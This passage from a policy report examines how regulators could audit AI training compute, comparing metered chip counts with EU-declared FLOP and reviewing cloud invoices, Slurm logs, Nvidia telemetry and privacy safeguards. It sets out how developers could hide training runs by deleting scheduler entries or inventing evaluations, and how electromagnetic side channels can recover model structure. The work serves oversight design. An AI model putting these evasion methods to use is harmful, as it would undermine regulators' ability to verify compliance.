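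Without that link, matching mainly shows one customer's total computation. A company that trained seven unrelated models at seven cloud companies could produce the same figures as one that split a single run among them, so an inspector would have to ask for evidence of what each job produced.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a platform for sharing this information, modelled on the one banks use to warn each other about fraud. Cloud companies would also report each large customer's total FLOP to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor twice a year, so a 90-day run could finish before anyone compared the records. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that sharing details of customers' training could expose trade secrets and raise antitrust concerns, so the exchange would need technical safeguards.

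The legal basis is also missing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that American cloud companies have no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they know with the government. As of July 2026, export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would give the export-control agency power to regulate that access.

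## Why do metered and declared training compute differ?

An auditor would add up the records for one model and compare the total with the figure the developer declared. The two will rarely match, even if every counter is accurate and the developer is honest, because a meter counts every operation and legal definitions of training compute exclude some.

### The European Commission's two methods

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how developers should calculate their figure. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They describe two methods. The hardware-based method is

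training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

This is the calculation that gave 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example cluster. The architecture-based method works out how many operations the model needs. For a large dense model, in which every token uses every weight, this is approximately

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model processes text and four more when software works backwards to adjust the parameter. In one of the guidelines' examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

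Developers may use another method if, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The true figure behind a declaration of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 4.3 to 8.1 × 10^25. Two acceptable estimates of the same run could differ by a factor of 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or almost 1.9. All operations count equally whatever the number format, so an auditor can add up a meter's separate counts for each format.

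Compute figures can also differ depending on what counts as one operation. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, uses the six-operation formula and puts the training compute of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, at 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives 9.9 × 10^22 for the same model. Most of the training figures in that paper are about half what the formula gives, as would happen if each multiplication and the addition that follows it were counted as one operation. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", and SmolLM3-3B is above that threshold by the first figure and just below it by the second.

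### What counts

Developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines give examples of computation that counts and computation that developers may leave out.

| Computation | Does it count in the EU? | Would a meter on the developer's chips record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps that lead to the finished model | Yes | Yes |
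| Generating training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes | Only if it ran on those chips |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses or merges | Yes | Only if it ran on those chips |
| Generating training data that is public | Need not | Only if it ran on those chips |
| Training a teacher model for distillation, or a model that scores answers | Need not | Only if it ran on those chips |
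| Recomputing activations to save memory | Need not | Yes |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Need not | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with generated data | Need not | Yes |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Generating data can take more computation than training on it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it, so leaving the games out of the count would have removed more than 99% of the total.

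The experts would leave out generated data that could train other models, because its value doesn't depend on the model in training. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's compromise gives developers an odd incentive to publish the data they generate, since doing so could apparently lower their declared total.

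The guidelines specify how to count compute for distillation, which the session tables did not determine. The student model whose table totaled 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be declared at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, plus the compute used to generate its training text if that text isn't public.

The European Commission had not mentioned a revision on its page for the guidelines as of April 2026. It has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026.

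California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect to bring it closer to SB 53. Neither statute provides a formula, an error margin or a list of exclusions like the Commission's, so a developer near 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether discarded samples count.

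### What a perfect meter would record

Suppose perfect meters in the example cluster show 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, all from one honest developer working on one model. The table subtracts work that the developer could leave out of a European declaration. The amounts are invented but plausible.

| Entry | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Meter reading | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Evaluations and safety tests, 2% of the total | −0.12 × 10^25 |
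| An abandoned version of the model, five days on all chips | −0.34 × 10^25 |
| Steps repeated after about 860 failures, 12 minutes each | −0.49 × 10^25 |
| Recomputed activations | −1.31 × 10^25 |
| Declared total | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The largest part of the difference comes from recomputing activations, a common way to save memory. Activations are the intermediate results a model produces as it processes text, and the chips need them again to adjust the weights. Software can discard activations and calculate them a second time instead of storing them all. Recomputing all of them adds two operations per weight per token to the usual six, so recomputation makes up a quarter of the chips' training operations. Many developers recompute only some activations, which makes the difference smaller.

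When a chip fails, the cluster returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then, so the meter counts those steps twice. The guidelines don't mention the lost first attempt, but it contributes nothing to the finished model.

The meter reading is 1.57 times the declaration, well beyond the 30% margin, even though nobody has done anything wrong. An auditor who treated every gap this large as evidence of cheating would accuse honest developers.

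Retraining can produce larger gaps. *Pythia* (2023), a paper on a set of open models for research, reports that training one model of each of the eight sizes takes 136,070 chip-hours. The researchers trained every size on two versions of the data and then had to retrain all of these models, so they used four times as many chip-hours, or 544,280.

Declared compute can also be higher than metered compute. A developer that starts from existing weights has to include their earlier training in the declaration, and that training may have taken place years before on another company's chips.

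### The comparison on 23 models

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 estimates from Epoch AI's database of models. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some differed by much more.

They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use an average. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. This is a convenient reporting rule, but it doesn't show that the average is more accurate. If the hardware figure is higher because it includes recomputation, the average mixes two different quantities.

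Comparing the two estimates is a useful check only if they are independent, and often they aren't. Developers usually report "model FLOP utilization", which is the tokens processed per second multiplied by the operations the model should need per token, divided by the chip's peak speed. Putting this value into the hardware formula cancels out the peak speed and leaves tokens multiplied by operations per token, which is the architecture-based method. The two estimates would then agree even if the chips had done a third more work through recomputation. Utilization measured with the tensor-core counters would give an independent estimate, though those counters have their own errors. The guidelines ask for average utilization without specifying which kind.

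For checking declared runs, the study suggests several steps:

- Compare the two estimates, and treat a difference of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance.
- Make a third estimate from the energy used in training.
- Ask cloud companies about the size and type of a customer's jobs.
- Compare the model's test scores with those expected for its declared compute, and investigate models that do unusually well.

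A tenfold limit is very loose, because the developer of the example cluster's model could declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, and still be within a factor of seven of the meter reading. Test scores are ambiguous evidence, because distillation and better algorithms can also make a model unusually good for its compute.

To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify large customers and chip sellers to disclose large sales. They could also keep a map of known clusters and use satellite images and energy data to look for missing ones. Test scores or reports from employees could expose a model that should have been declared, and EU law already protects employees who report violations. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so most of these measures would need help from other governments. The measures could help an auditor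 find a cluster, but would not show how much of its computation should have been declared.

### Apertus, line by line

The Swiss model Apertus is a good test case because its developers publish so much about it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. They used up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

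| Line | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Six-operation formula | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion |
| Attention | 0.48 × 10^24 FLOP | Calculated from the model's published dimensions |
| Declared total | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP | Published |
| Chip-hours at full speed | 5.8 million | 15 trillion tokens at the published 723 tokens per second per chip |
| Chip-hours of the main run | About 6 million | Published |
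| Chip-hours with overheads | 8.8 million | 4,096 chips for the published estimate of 90 days |
| Energy | 5 GWh | Published, assuming 560 watts per chip |

The first three lines agree to within 1%. The short formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the text. Including it adds about 7% here. Erben and colleagues found a similar difference of 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

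The chip-hours also agree once it is clear what each figure counts. The published 6 million excludes time spent loading the weights and time lost to failures, downtime and early performance problems, so it should be close to the 5.8 million needed at full speed. The 90 days is the team's estimate of how long training would realistically take, including overheads, once the system was set up.

The published energy figure of 5 GWh matches the 8.8 million chip-hours for the 90 days, at 560 watts per chip. The published 6 million chip-hours would use only 3.4 GWh at that power. An auditor who divided the published energy by the published chip-hours would get 830 watts per chip, well above the 660-watt limit set on these chips. The energy figure is also not independent evidence, because it relies on the team's assumption of 560 watts.

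Multiplying the chips' full speed by their total hours could change the model's legal status. At full speed, each chip performed about 325 trillion useful operations per second. Over 8.8 million chip-hours, that gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the European threshold and 54% above the declared total. This figure is too high because the speed was measured while the chips were training, but the hours include time they spent loading or waiting.

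The two can differ greatly, as they do for the successor model. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe further training of the same weights on about 2 trillion tokens and publish a log of each phase. The first 70-billion-parameter phase covered 0.4 trillion tokens in 21 segments lasting 158 hours in total. At the logged speed, the training itself needed only 76 hours. Much of the rest was spent starting up, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalling before failures. An estimate that assumed full speed for all 158 hours would be about twice the true figure.

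The short formula underestimates the computation in the last phase, when the model learned to handle texts of 262,144 tokens. The logged speeds imply about 1.4 trillion operations per token, compared with 0.42 trillion from the formula, because attention takes more operations per token in longer texts.

The logged phases add up to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model. European rules also count the training behind the original weights, which brings the total before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the threshold, but the true figure would be just above it if the estimate were too low by the full 30% margin.

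The log covers about 2 million chip-hours across both model sizes, while the project was allocated 9 million. According to Xu and colleagues, the log leaves out some training phases, the later training stages, evaluations and comparison experiments. This work could explain the gap, but they don't say how many hours each part took, so an auditor couldn't check whether it does.

### Asking for an itemised explanation

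An auditor who finds a gap between metered and declared compute would start by asking the developer for a breakdown of the undeclared work. The AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from developers. The breakdown should describe each piece of work, when it ran, which chips it used, how many operations it took, and why the developer didn't declare it. The auditor can match the dates and chips to the usage logs and check that no work appears twice.

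Readers can catch some mistakes in a declared total by adding up its parts, if the paper lists them. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* reports that its three small models took 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total, but the entries in its table, including the teacher's work, add up to 4.4 × 10^22. The lower figure is probably a typing error, because the higher one fits the paper's statement that the total was less than 12% of the compute used to train the teacher.

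A breakdown can add up and still be false, so the next step is to re-run some of the listed work on chips that both sides trust, such as the neutral cluster in Shavit's design. The auditor should choose samples at random, in proportion to their FLOP, so that larger entries are more likely to be checked. If 5% of the listed computation were false in a way that re-running could expose, 59 samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it. If each sample is one 100,000th of the example cluster's work, or about 78 seconds on all 20,000 chips, re-running all 59 would take 100 similar chips about 11 days at the same utilization.

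### What re-running can confirm

Re-running a few training steps on metered chips shows how many operations each step takes, including recomputation. The auditor can multiply this by the number of steps to check two of the largest figures in the breakdown. If the developer has kept the necessary files, the auditor can also apply Shavit's test to the training between two checkpoints. The same approach works for generated data if the developer has kept the discarded samples and the model that produced them.

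Chip-hours and energy are harder to reproduce, because large clusters lose time to communication between chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that 4,096 chips worked at about 80% of the efficiency of a small group on the same task. A neutral cluster of 100 chips would probably need fewer chip-hours to perform the same operations.

Even an unusually open developer may not keep enough data to repeat every training step. Training software stores running averages that guide each change to the weights, and these make up about 90% of a checkpoint. For the larger *Apertus 1.5* model, deleting them reduced a checkpoint from about 1.2 terabytes to 132 gigabytes, so the team kept them only at the boundaries between phases. An auditor could use the checkpoints in between to measure how much computation a step takes, but not to reproduce the exact weights that followed. An audit rule would have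 to specify which full checkpoints developers must keep, and for how long.

Re-running also can't prove that the work took place when the developer says it did. An evaluation doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer could invent one, supply code that runs, and use the entry to account for compute used for hidden training. Hashes of the weights in the chip's log would help by showing which model was in memory at the time. For repeated steps, the auditor can likewise measure how much compute one step uses, but needs the logs to establish how often the cluster crashed and returned to an earlier checkpoint.

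Re-running an experiment also cannot show what the developer did with the results. A "failed" experiment may have produced data or weights that went into the final model, and European rules would then count its compute. To check this, the auditor would have to trace the final model's inputs.

In the example cluster's breakdown, the evaluations, the abandoned version and the repeated steps add up to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer had invented all three, it could have used that compute for a hidden training run just below the European threshold. Re-running the declared training would not expose the hidden run, because every step of the declared training could be genuine.

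## What can billing and scheduler records already show?

An auditor who doubts an entry in a developer's breakdown can compare it with records that companies already keep for ordinary business reasons. These records require no new hardware.

| Record | Typical entry | How long it lasts | Who could alter it | How close it comes to training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoice | Customer, type of machine, hours, price | Several years, under tax law | The cloud company; the customer can change only its own copy | A ceiling: chip-hours × peak speed |
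| Reservation contract | Number and type of chips, dates, price | Usually the life of the contract and some years after | Neither side alone, if both hold signed copies | The same ceiling, known before the run starts |
| Scheduler database | Job, user, machines, start and end times | Until an administrator deletes it | The cluster's administrator | A ceiling for one job |
| Fleet monitoring | Each GPU's clock speed, tensor activity, energy use and traffic | One year by default in Nvidia's service | The machine's owner, before the data leaves the machine | An estimate of the operations, but not of which model they served |

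If the developer of the example cluster rented its chips, the invoices would list 2,500 eight-chip machines for 2,160 hours each. That comes to 43.2 million chip-hours, which gives the same ceiling of 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. Customers usually pay for reserved machines even when they sit idle, so the invoices may include unused hours. British companies generally have to keep such records for six years for tax purposes, which is long enough for most audits of a past training run.

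### One scheduler entry in FLOP

A scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which machines. Many research and AI clusters use a free one called Slurm, which can record every job in a database. An invented entry for the example cluster might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Job number and name | 70412, "main-v7" |
| User and account | u318, pretraining |
| Machines and GPUs | 2,500 and 20,000 |
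| Time elapsed | 2 days |
| Final state | Timeout (the job reached its time limit) |

Two days is 172,800 seconds, so at peak speed the job could have performed

20,000 × 10^15 × 172,800 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That figure assumes 16-bit numbers, but the entry doesn't record the number format. It also doesn't record whether the GPUs did any work, because Slurm logs the chips it has set aside for a job. The auditor can narrow the range with information from other sources.

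| What the auditor knows | Size of the job |
|---|---|
| The entry alone, with numbers of 8 bits or more | 0 to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The job used 16-bit numbers | 0 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilization was between 25% and 50% | 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Monitoring software measured 40%, give or take 4.1 points | 1.2 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last row uses the error that Pedersen and colleagues found for large jobs. The scheduler records which machines were assigned to a job and when, and the monitoring software records how heavily those machines were used. An auditor needs both records to attribute operations to a job.

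If every job ran for two days, the 90-day run would appear as 45 such entries, each below the European threshold. Job names are weak evidence that the entries belong together, because users choose them freely. Work that an administrator starts directly on a machine, without Slurm, leaves no entry.

Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless an administrator sets a time for deleting them. But it stores them unsigned in an ordinary database, so anyone with administrator access can change or delete them.

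### Cloud companies as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies keep usage records for AI regulators, much as banks and telephone companies keep records for law enforcement. A regulator could ask for a customer's overall usage, but the details would stay confidential unless an investigation required them. After an accident or crime involving an AI model, the records could help establish who built it.

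The study drew on companies' privacy policies and on interviews with six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024. It sorts the data by how easily a customer could distort it:

- **Customer details**, such as names, addresses and payment cards. Companies already collect these, but customers can fake many of them.
- **Billing data**, such as the type of hardware and the hours used. Companies already collect this too, and customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter.
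- **Power use and network traffic.** Companies collect these to keep their services running. A customer could change the readings by restructuring its work, probably at some cost in speed.
- **Activity inside each chip.** Some companies collect this, and customers could distort it in the same way.
- **Code and data.** Companies normally can't inspect these, by design.

Billing data is the hardest record for a customer to falsify, but it is also one of the least precise. It gives what Heim and colleagues call a "theoretical" compute budget, the most computation the rented chips could have done. They would use readings from the chips for a closer, "empirical" estimate. They also note that no major cloud company has published exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, so an auditor would first have to learn what each company's figures include.

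### The reporting rule that never took effect

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies keep such records for foreign customers. The companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a large AI model. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110. Critics argued that the identity checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American companies less competitive. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the proposal left out domestic customers, whose models could pose the same risks.

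The reporting requirement lost its basis when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and CNAS found in 2026 that no binding requirement had replaced it.

The Commerce Department has since used export controls instead. Its Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that those controls did not cover the sale of cloud computing capacity, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that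 already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip in the example cluster would score 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them would reach the limit. At 40% utilization, 750 chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the European threshold.

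To comply with the rule, a data centre has to know who ultimately owns each customer and how many chips that customer can use, including at other sites linked to it. A record of this would be valuable to an auditor. But the rule limits capacity, not completed work, and the licence requirement doesn't make anyone report a training run.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced its own monitoring service in December 2025. The company said at the time that the service was opt-in and that Nvidia GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free to companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

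The customer installs a small open-source program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads the GPUs' measurements and streams them to Nvidia's cloud service, so Nvidia receives the data as well as the customer, who can view it on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains that customers can also choose to share the data with another organization, such as their cloud company. This arrangement does not send the data to a regulator.

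Besides the serial numbers, clock speeds and memory readings already mentioned, Nvidia's list of the data includes the server's public internet address, the time it last started, and each GPU's tensor activity, power draw, energy use, and bytes sent and received over NVLink and PCIe. Pedersen and colleagues' formula uses clock speed and tensor activity, so Nvidia already receives the readings it needs to estimate how many operations each enrolled GPU performs. The agent also records tensor activity separately for 16-bit, integer and double-precision work. The list doesn't include the names of jobs, users or models, so an auditor would still need the scheduler's database to divide the total among training runs.

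The service also has a cryptographic check, which runs daily or on request. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It can reveal altered firmware, but it doesn't prove that the usage readings are true, because those pass through a program on a server that the customer controls, and the customer could run a modified version.

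The customer also decides how long Nvidia keeps the data. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* lists a default of 365 days. The energy reading resets whenever the GPU's driver reloads, so it isn't a lifetime total. Customers can set the service to remove offline machines automatically, though it keeps a list of those it removes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. An audit rule would have to fix the retention period and require an explanation for each missing machine.

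Public debate about the service has focused on smuggling. On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that, according to Representative Foster, Nvidia had privately called chip tracking feasible. The company never put this in writing, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). The report noted that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia had confirmed that to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

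On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, five times as many as the example cluster has. Nvidia's stated purpose is to verify where its products are and who has them, but it will also receive the neoclouds' usage readings if they install the standard agent. The requirement doesn't apply to American developers' own data centres.

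### Bills that both sides can check

A cloud company and its customer have opposite financial interests in how much usage the company records. Computer scientists have worked since at least 2011 on records that both could accept. In *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services*, published that year, Sekar and Maniatis argued that customers should be able to confirm that their programs consumed the resources on the bill and that this consumption was justified under an agreed policy. The second check matters because a badly managed machine can make a program use more processor time than it needs.

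*Towards Verifiable Resource Accounting for Outsourced Computation* (Chen, Maniatis and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype called Alibi, which places a small trusted monitor beneath the cloud company's software. The monitor observes how much processor time and memory each customer's virtual machine receives and reports this to the customer, who can compare it with the bill.

Later systems moved the measurement into trusted execution environments. *AccTEE* (Goltzsche and colleagues, 2019) automatically adds counting instructions to a customer's program and runs it in a protected area that neither the customer nor the provider can alter. The counting slowed programs by at most 10% in tests. *S-FaaS* (Alder and colleagues, 2019), designed for services that charge by the fraction of a second, added less than 6.3% to running times.

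These prototypes show that two parties who distrust each other can share one usage record with modest overhead. They measured the use of ordinary processors and memory, not GPUs, so none of them counted training FLOP. The later two also depend on Intel's SGX, so they are vulnerable to the same physical attacks.

Applying this work to a legal threshold also changes the motives. In a billing dispute, the cloud company wants a high figure and the customer wants a low one. But if reporting a large customer's training run would lose the company that customer, both may prefer a low figure. They could raise the hourly price to keep the payment the same, and a monitor that reports only to them would not expose this.

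### When the developer owns the machines

A developer that owns its data centres, such as Google or Meta, has no independent seller whose records an auditor could check. Other developers have close financial ties to their suppliers, such as OpenAI's to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both companies profit from rapid progress in AI.

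If the example cluster's owner deleted 15 of the 45 scheduler entries for its run, the remaining 30 would suggest about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.2 × 10^25, and no customer's invoice would contradict them. The chip maker's sales records would show only how many chips the owner bought. For a company such as Google, which designs its own chips, even that number would have to come from the factory. The electricity company's bills would show that the site used about 20 GWh during the missing 30 days, so the owner couldn't claim that the chips were switched off, but could claim they were serving customers.

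Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company couldn't escape them by having no outside customers. They also suggest surprise inspections, protection for whistleblowers, a registry of chip sales, and eventually licences that require cloud companies to be sufficiently independent of the developers they supply. An easier step would be for owners to send a daily hash of the scheduler database to outside witnesses, as in the public logs described earlier. Owners could then no longer delete old entries unnoticed, but they could still avoid recording a job in the first place.

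## What do usage records reveal about customers, and can that be avoided?

An auditor who collects usage records also learns things that no compute law requires. O'Gara and colleagues warn that companies could lose trade secrets and that governments could use the chips to extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. More detailed records carry more risk. The table starts with the least revealing records, and its last three rows are signals that a chip gives off whether or not it has a meter.

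| Record or signal | Readings | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Total for a site | One a month | Volume of business; roughly when a large run began and ended |
| Total for each chip | One a day | The dates of a run and the number of chips in it |
| Ordinary telemetry | One to nine a second | Whether a chip is training, and which of several known designs |
| Detailed counters | One set for each kernel | Upper and lower limits on a model's size |
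| Magnetic field beside a power cable | 47,000 a second | The order, type and settings of a network's layers |
| Radio waves from a GPU | 8 million a second | The same, from several metres away |
| Electromagnetic field just above the chip | 20 billion a second | The weights of a very small network |

### What totals give away

Even a daily total can reveal how much business a company does. Generating text takes about two operations per active weight for each token. Suppose a competitor learns that a company's inference chips performed 10^22 operations in one day, running a model that uses 23.4 billion weights per token, as Beam does. Each token takes about 47 billion operations, so the total corresponds to about 210 billion tokens. The competitor can then multiply by the company's published prices to get a rough estimate of the day's revenue.

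Totals also announce new models. The example cluster's daily count would jump to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP when its run began and drop 90 days later, probably well before the developer released anything. A competitor who could guess the model's size could then estimate how much data it was trained on. For a dense model with 400 billion weights, the six-operation formula gives

6.2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 400 billion) ≈ 26 trillion tokens.

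Competitors can already find out some of this once a model is on sale. Ellis (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, concludes that the interfaces companies use to sell access to language models don't fully hide the models' architecture. A usage log would reveal the most new information about models still in training or never released.

### Is slow telemetry private?

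The nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari call "privacy-preserving" may still reveal something about a model. Rahman and Tajdari use the term because the signals measure physical effects, such as heat and power draw, and give no access to the model's weights, training data or settings.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test of this with very similar readings, taken from 3,430 training jobs on a research cluster. The jobs used 26 variants of ten network designs, and some variants differed only in depth or width. The data from each GPU covered about a minute, with 540 readings of seven measurements: GPU and memory utilization, free and used memory, two temperatures, and power draw. A random forest identified the correct variant 93% of the time from a minute in the middle of a job. The best result from the first minute,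 when many jobs are still loading data, was 83%.

These readings came nine times a second, compared with once a second for Rahman and Tajdari. The slower rate probably gives customers little protection. The most accurate method reduced each minute of readings to 28 numbers, which describe how much each measurement varied and how closely each pair of measurements rose and fell together. These numbers don't depend on the order of the readings, so a slower meter could produce equally good ones by recording for longer. At one reading a second, it would need nine minutes to collect the 540 readings that the faster meter collected in one, and a large training run lasts for months.

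The software in the experiment had already seen examples of all 26 variants, so it could pick a known design from a list but couldn't describe an unfamiliar one. This is an important limit. Most frontier language models are variations on the transformer, so a competitor would want to know their exact dimensions, and nobody has shown that slow telemetry reveals those dimensions.

Slow telemetry protects weights and training data well, but calling it "privacy-preserving" overstates the protection. One way to justify the term would be to run the classifier inside the data centre and send the auditor only the result. The auditor would then need proof that nobody had replaced the classifier.

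### Counters and emissions

Detailed counters reveal more because they describe each kernel separately, and the amount of work in a kernel depends on the size of the matrices it multiplies. The published code for the WAVE system, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses these counters to check claims about a model's size. Its tests check whether the software can detect that a model violates a size limit set 25% above or below its true size. An auditor could use this to confirm that a model is as small as its developer declared, but a competitor with the same counters could estimate the model's size. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* reports that raw performance events are enough to reconstruct how a program arranges its data in a GPU's memory.

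Faster physical measurements can expose a network's structure. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second during inference. Each kind of operation draws a different current, and the current dips sharply between operations. A classifier matched 96.8% of the readings to the right operation. For 40 of 64 test networks, the team recovered the whole sequence of operations without a mistake. They also estimated the settings of convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, with 96–97% accuracy.

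The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, not on the values in the calculation, so this method didn't reveal any weights. The team expected slower sampling to miss short operations, and telemetry read once a second is far too slow to reveal layers in this way.

The current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognize training took readings about 200 times as fast as the $3 sensor. An auditor who installed such probes might learn far more than whether a chip was training, so the probes' raw recordings would need at least as much protection as the chips' own logs.

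Radio waves carry similar information over a longer distance. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used a receiver and antenna that fit in a backpack. They took 8 million readings a second from five models of consumer GPU, filtered out noise, and cut the data to 10,000 readings a second to save computation. On 260 networks new to their software, it identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the signal and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right.

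Most of these recordings came from one metre away. In tests on one of the GPUs, accuracy in identifying layer types was still above 86% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. A concrete wall reduced accuracy in identifying settings only slightly, from 88.4% to 85.7%. However, each recording captured one GPU running one network. A frontier model is spread over many GPUs, each giving off its own signal, and the team left that case for future work. The team suggested using several antennas, which might separate the signals of a few GPUs, but the example cluster has 20,000. Rules for on-site inspections should still cover what equipment inspectors may carry.

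Recovering weights takes much closer access. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network whose inputs they knew. They held a probe just above the exposed chip of a small Nvidia board and took 20 billion readings a second. They also detected signals from a language model on a gaming GPU a metre away, through glass, but describe this result as exploratory. No published attack comes close to copying a frontier model this way.

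### Reporting less

The simplest remedy is to report totals less often, or to report only whether a total has passed a legal threshold. A quarterly report would reveal the start date of the example cluster's run only to within three months.

Even a threshold report can reveal how fast a cluster is computing. Suppose the cluster sends a message as soon as its count passes 10^25 FLOP and another at 10^26. At 40% utilization, the messages would arrive on days 15 and 145. Anyone who saw both could work out that the cluster performed 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 130 days, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Reporting only on fixed dates whether the count has passed each threshold would hide the speed, but the auditor would learn of a violation later.

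Short reports are also harder to check. An auditor can compare a total with electricity bills or the developer's declaration, but can do little to check a report that says only "no". Someone also still has to add up 20,000 separate counts, and will see all of them in the process.

### Masks that cancel

Electricity companies faced the same problem with smart meters. Frequent readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they use, but the company mainly needs a bill for each household and a total for each neighbourhood. In 2011 Klaus Kursawe, George Danezis and Markulf Kohlweiss published secure aggregation methods that calculate neighbourhood totals without revealing any single reading.

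Suppose three chips have counts of 24, 31 and 18 quadrillion FLOP, which add to 73. Each pair of chips agrees on a secret random number, or mask. One chip in the pair adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, like a three-digit mileage counter.

| Chip | Count | Mask shared by A and B (417) | Mask shared by A and C (862) | Mask shared by B and C (305) | Number sent |
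|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | +417 | +862 | | 303 |
| B | 31 | −417 | | +305 | 919 |
| C | 18 | | −862 | −305 | 851 |

The auditor receives 303, 919 and 851. Each number is as random as the masks, so on its own it reveals nothing about that chip's count. Together they add up to 2,073, which wraps around to 73. Each mask was added once and subtracted once, so all three cancel out in the total.

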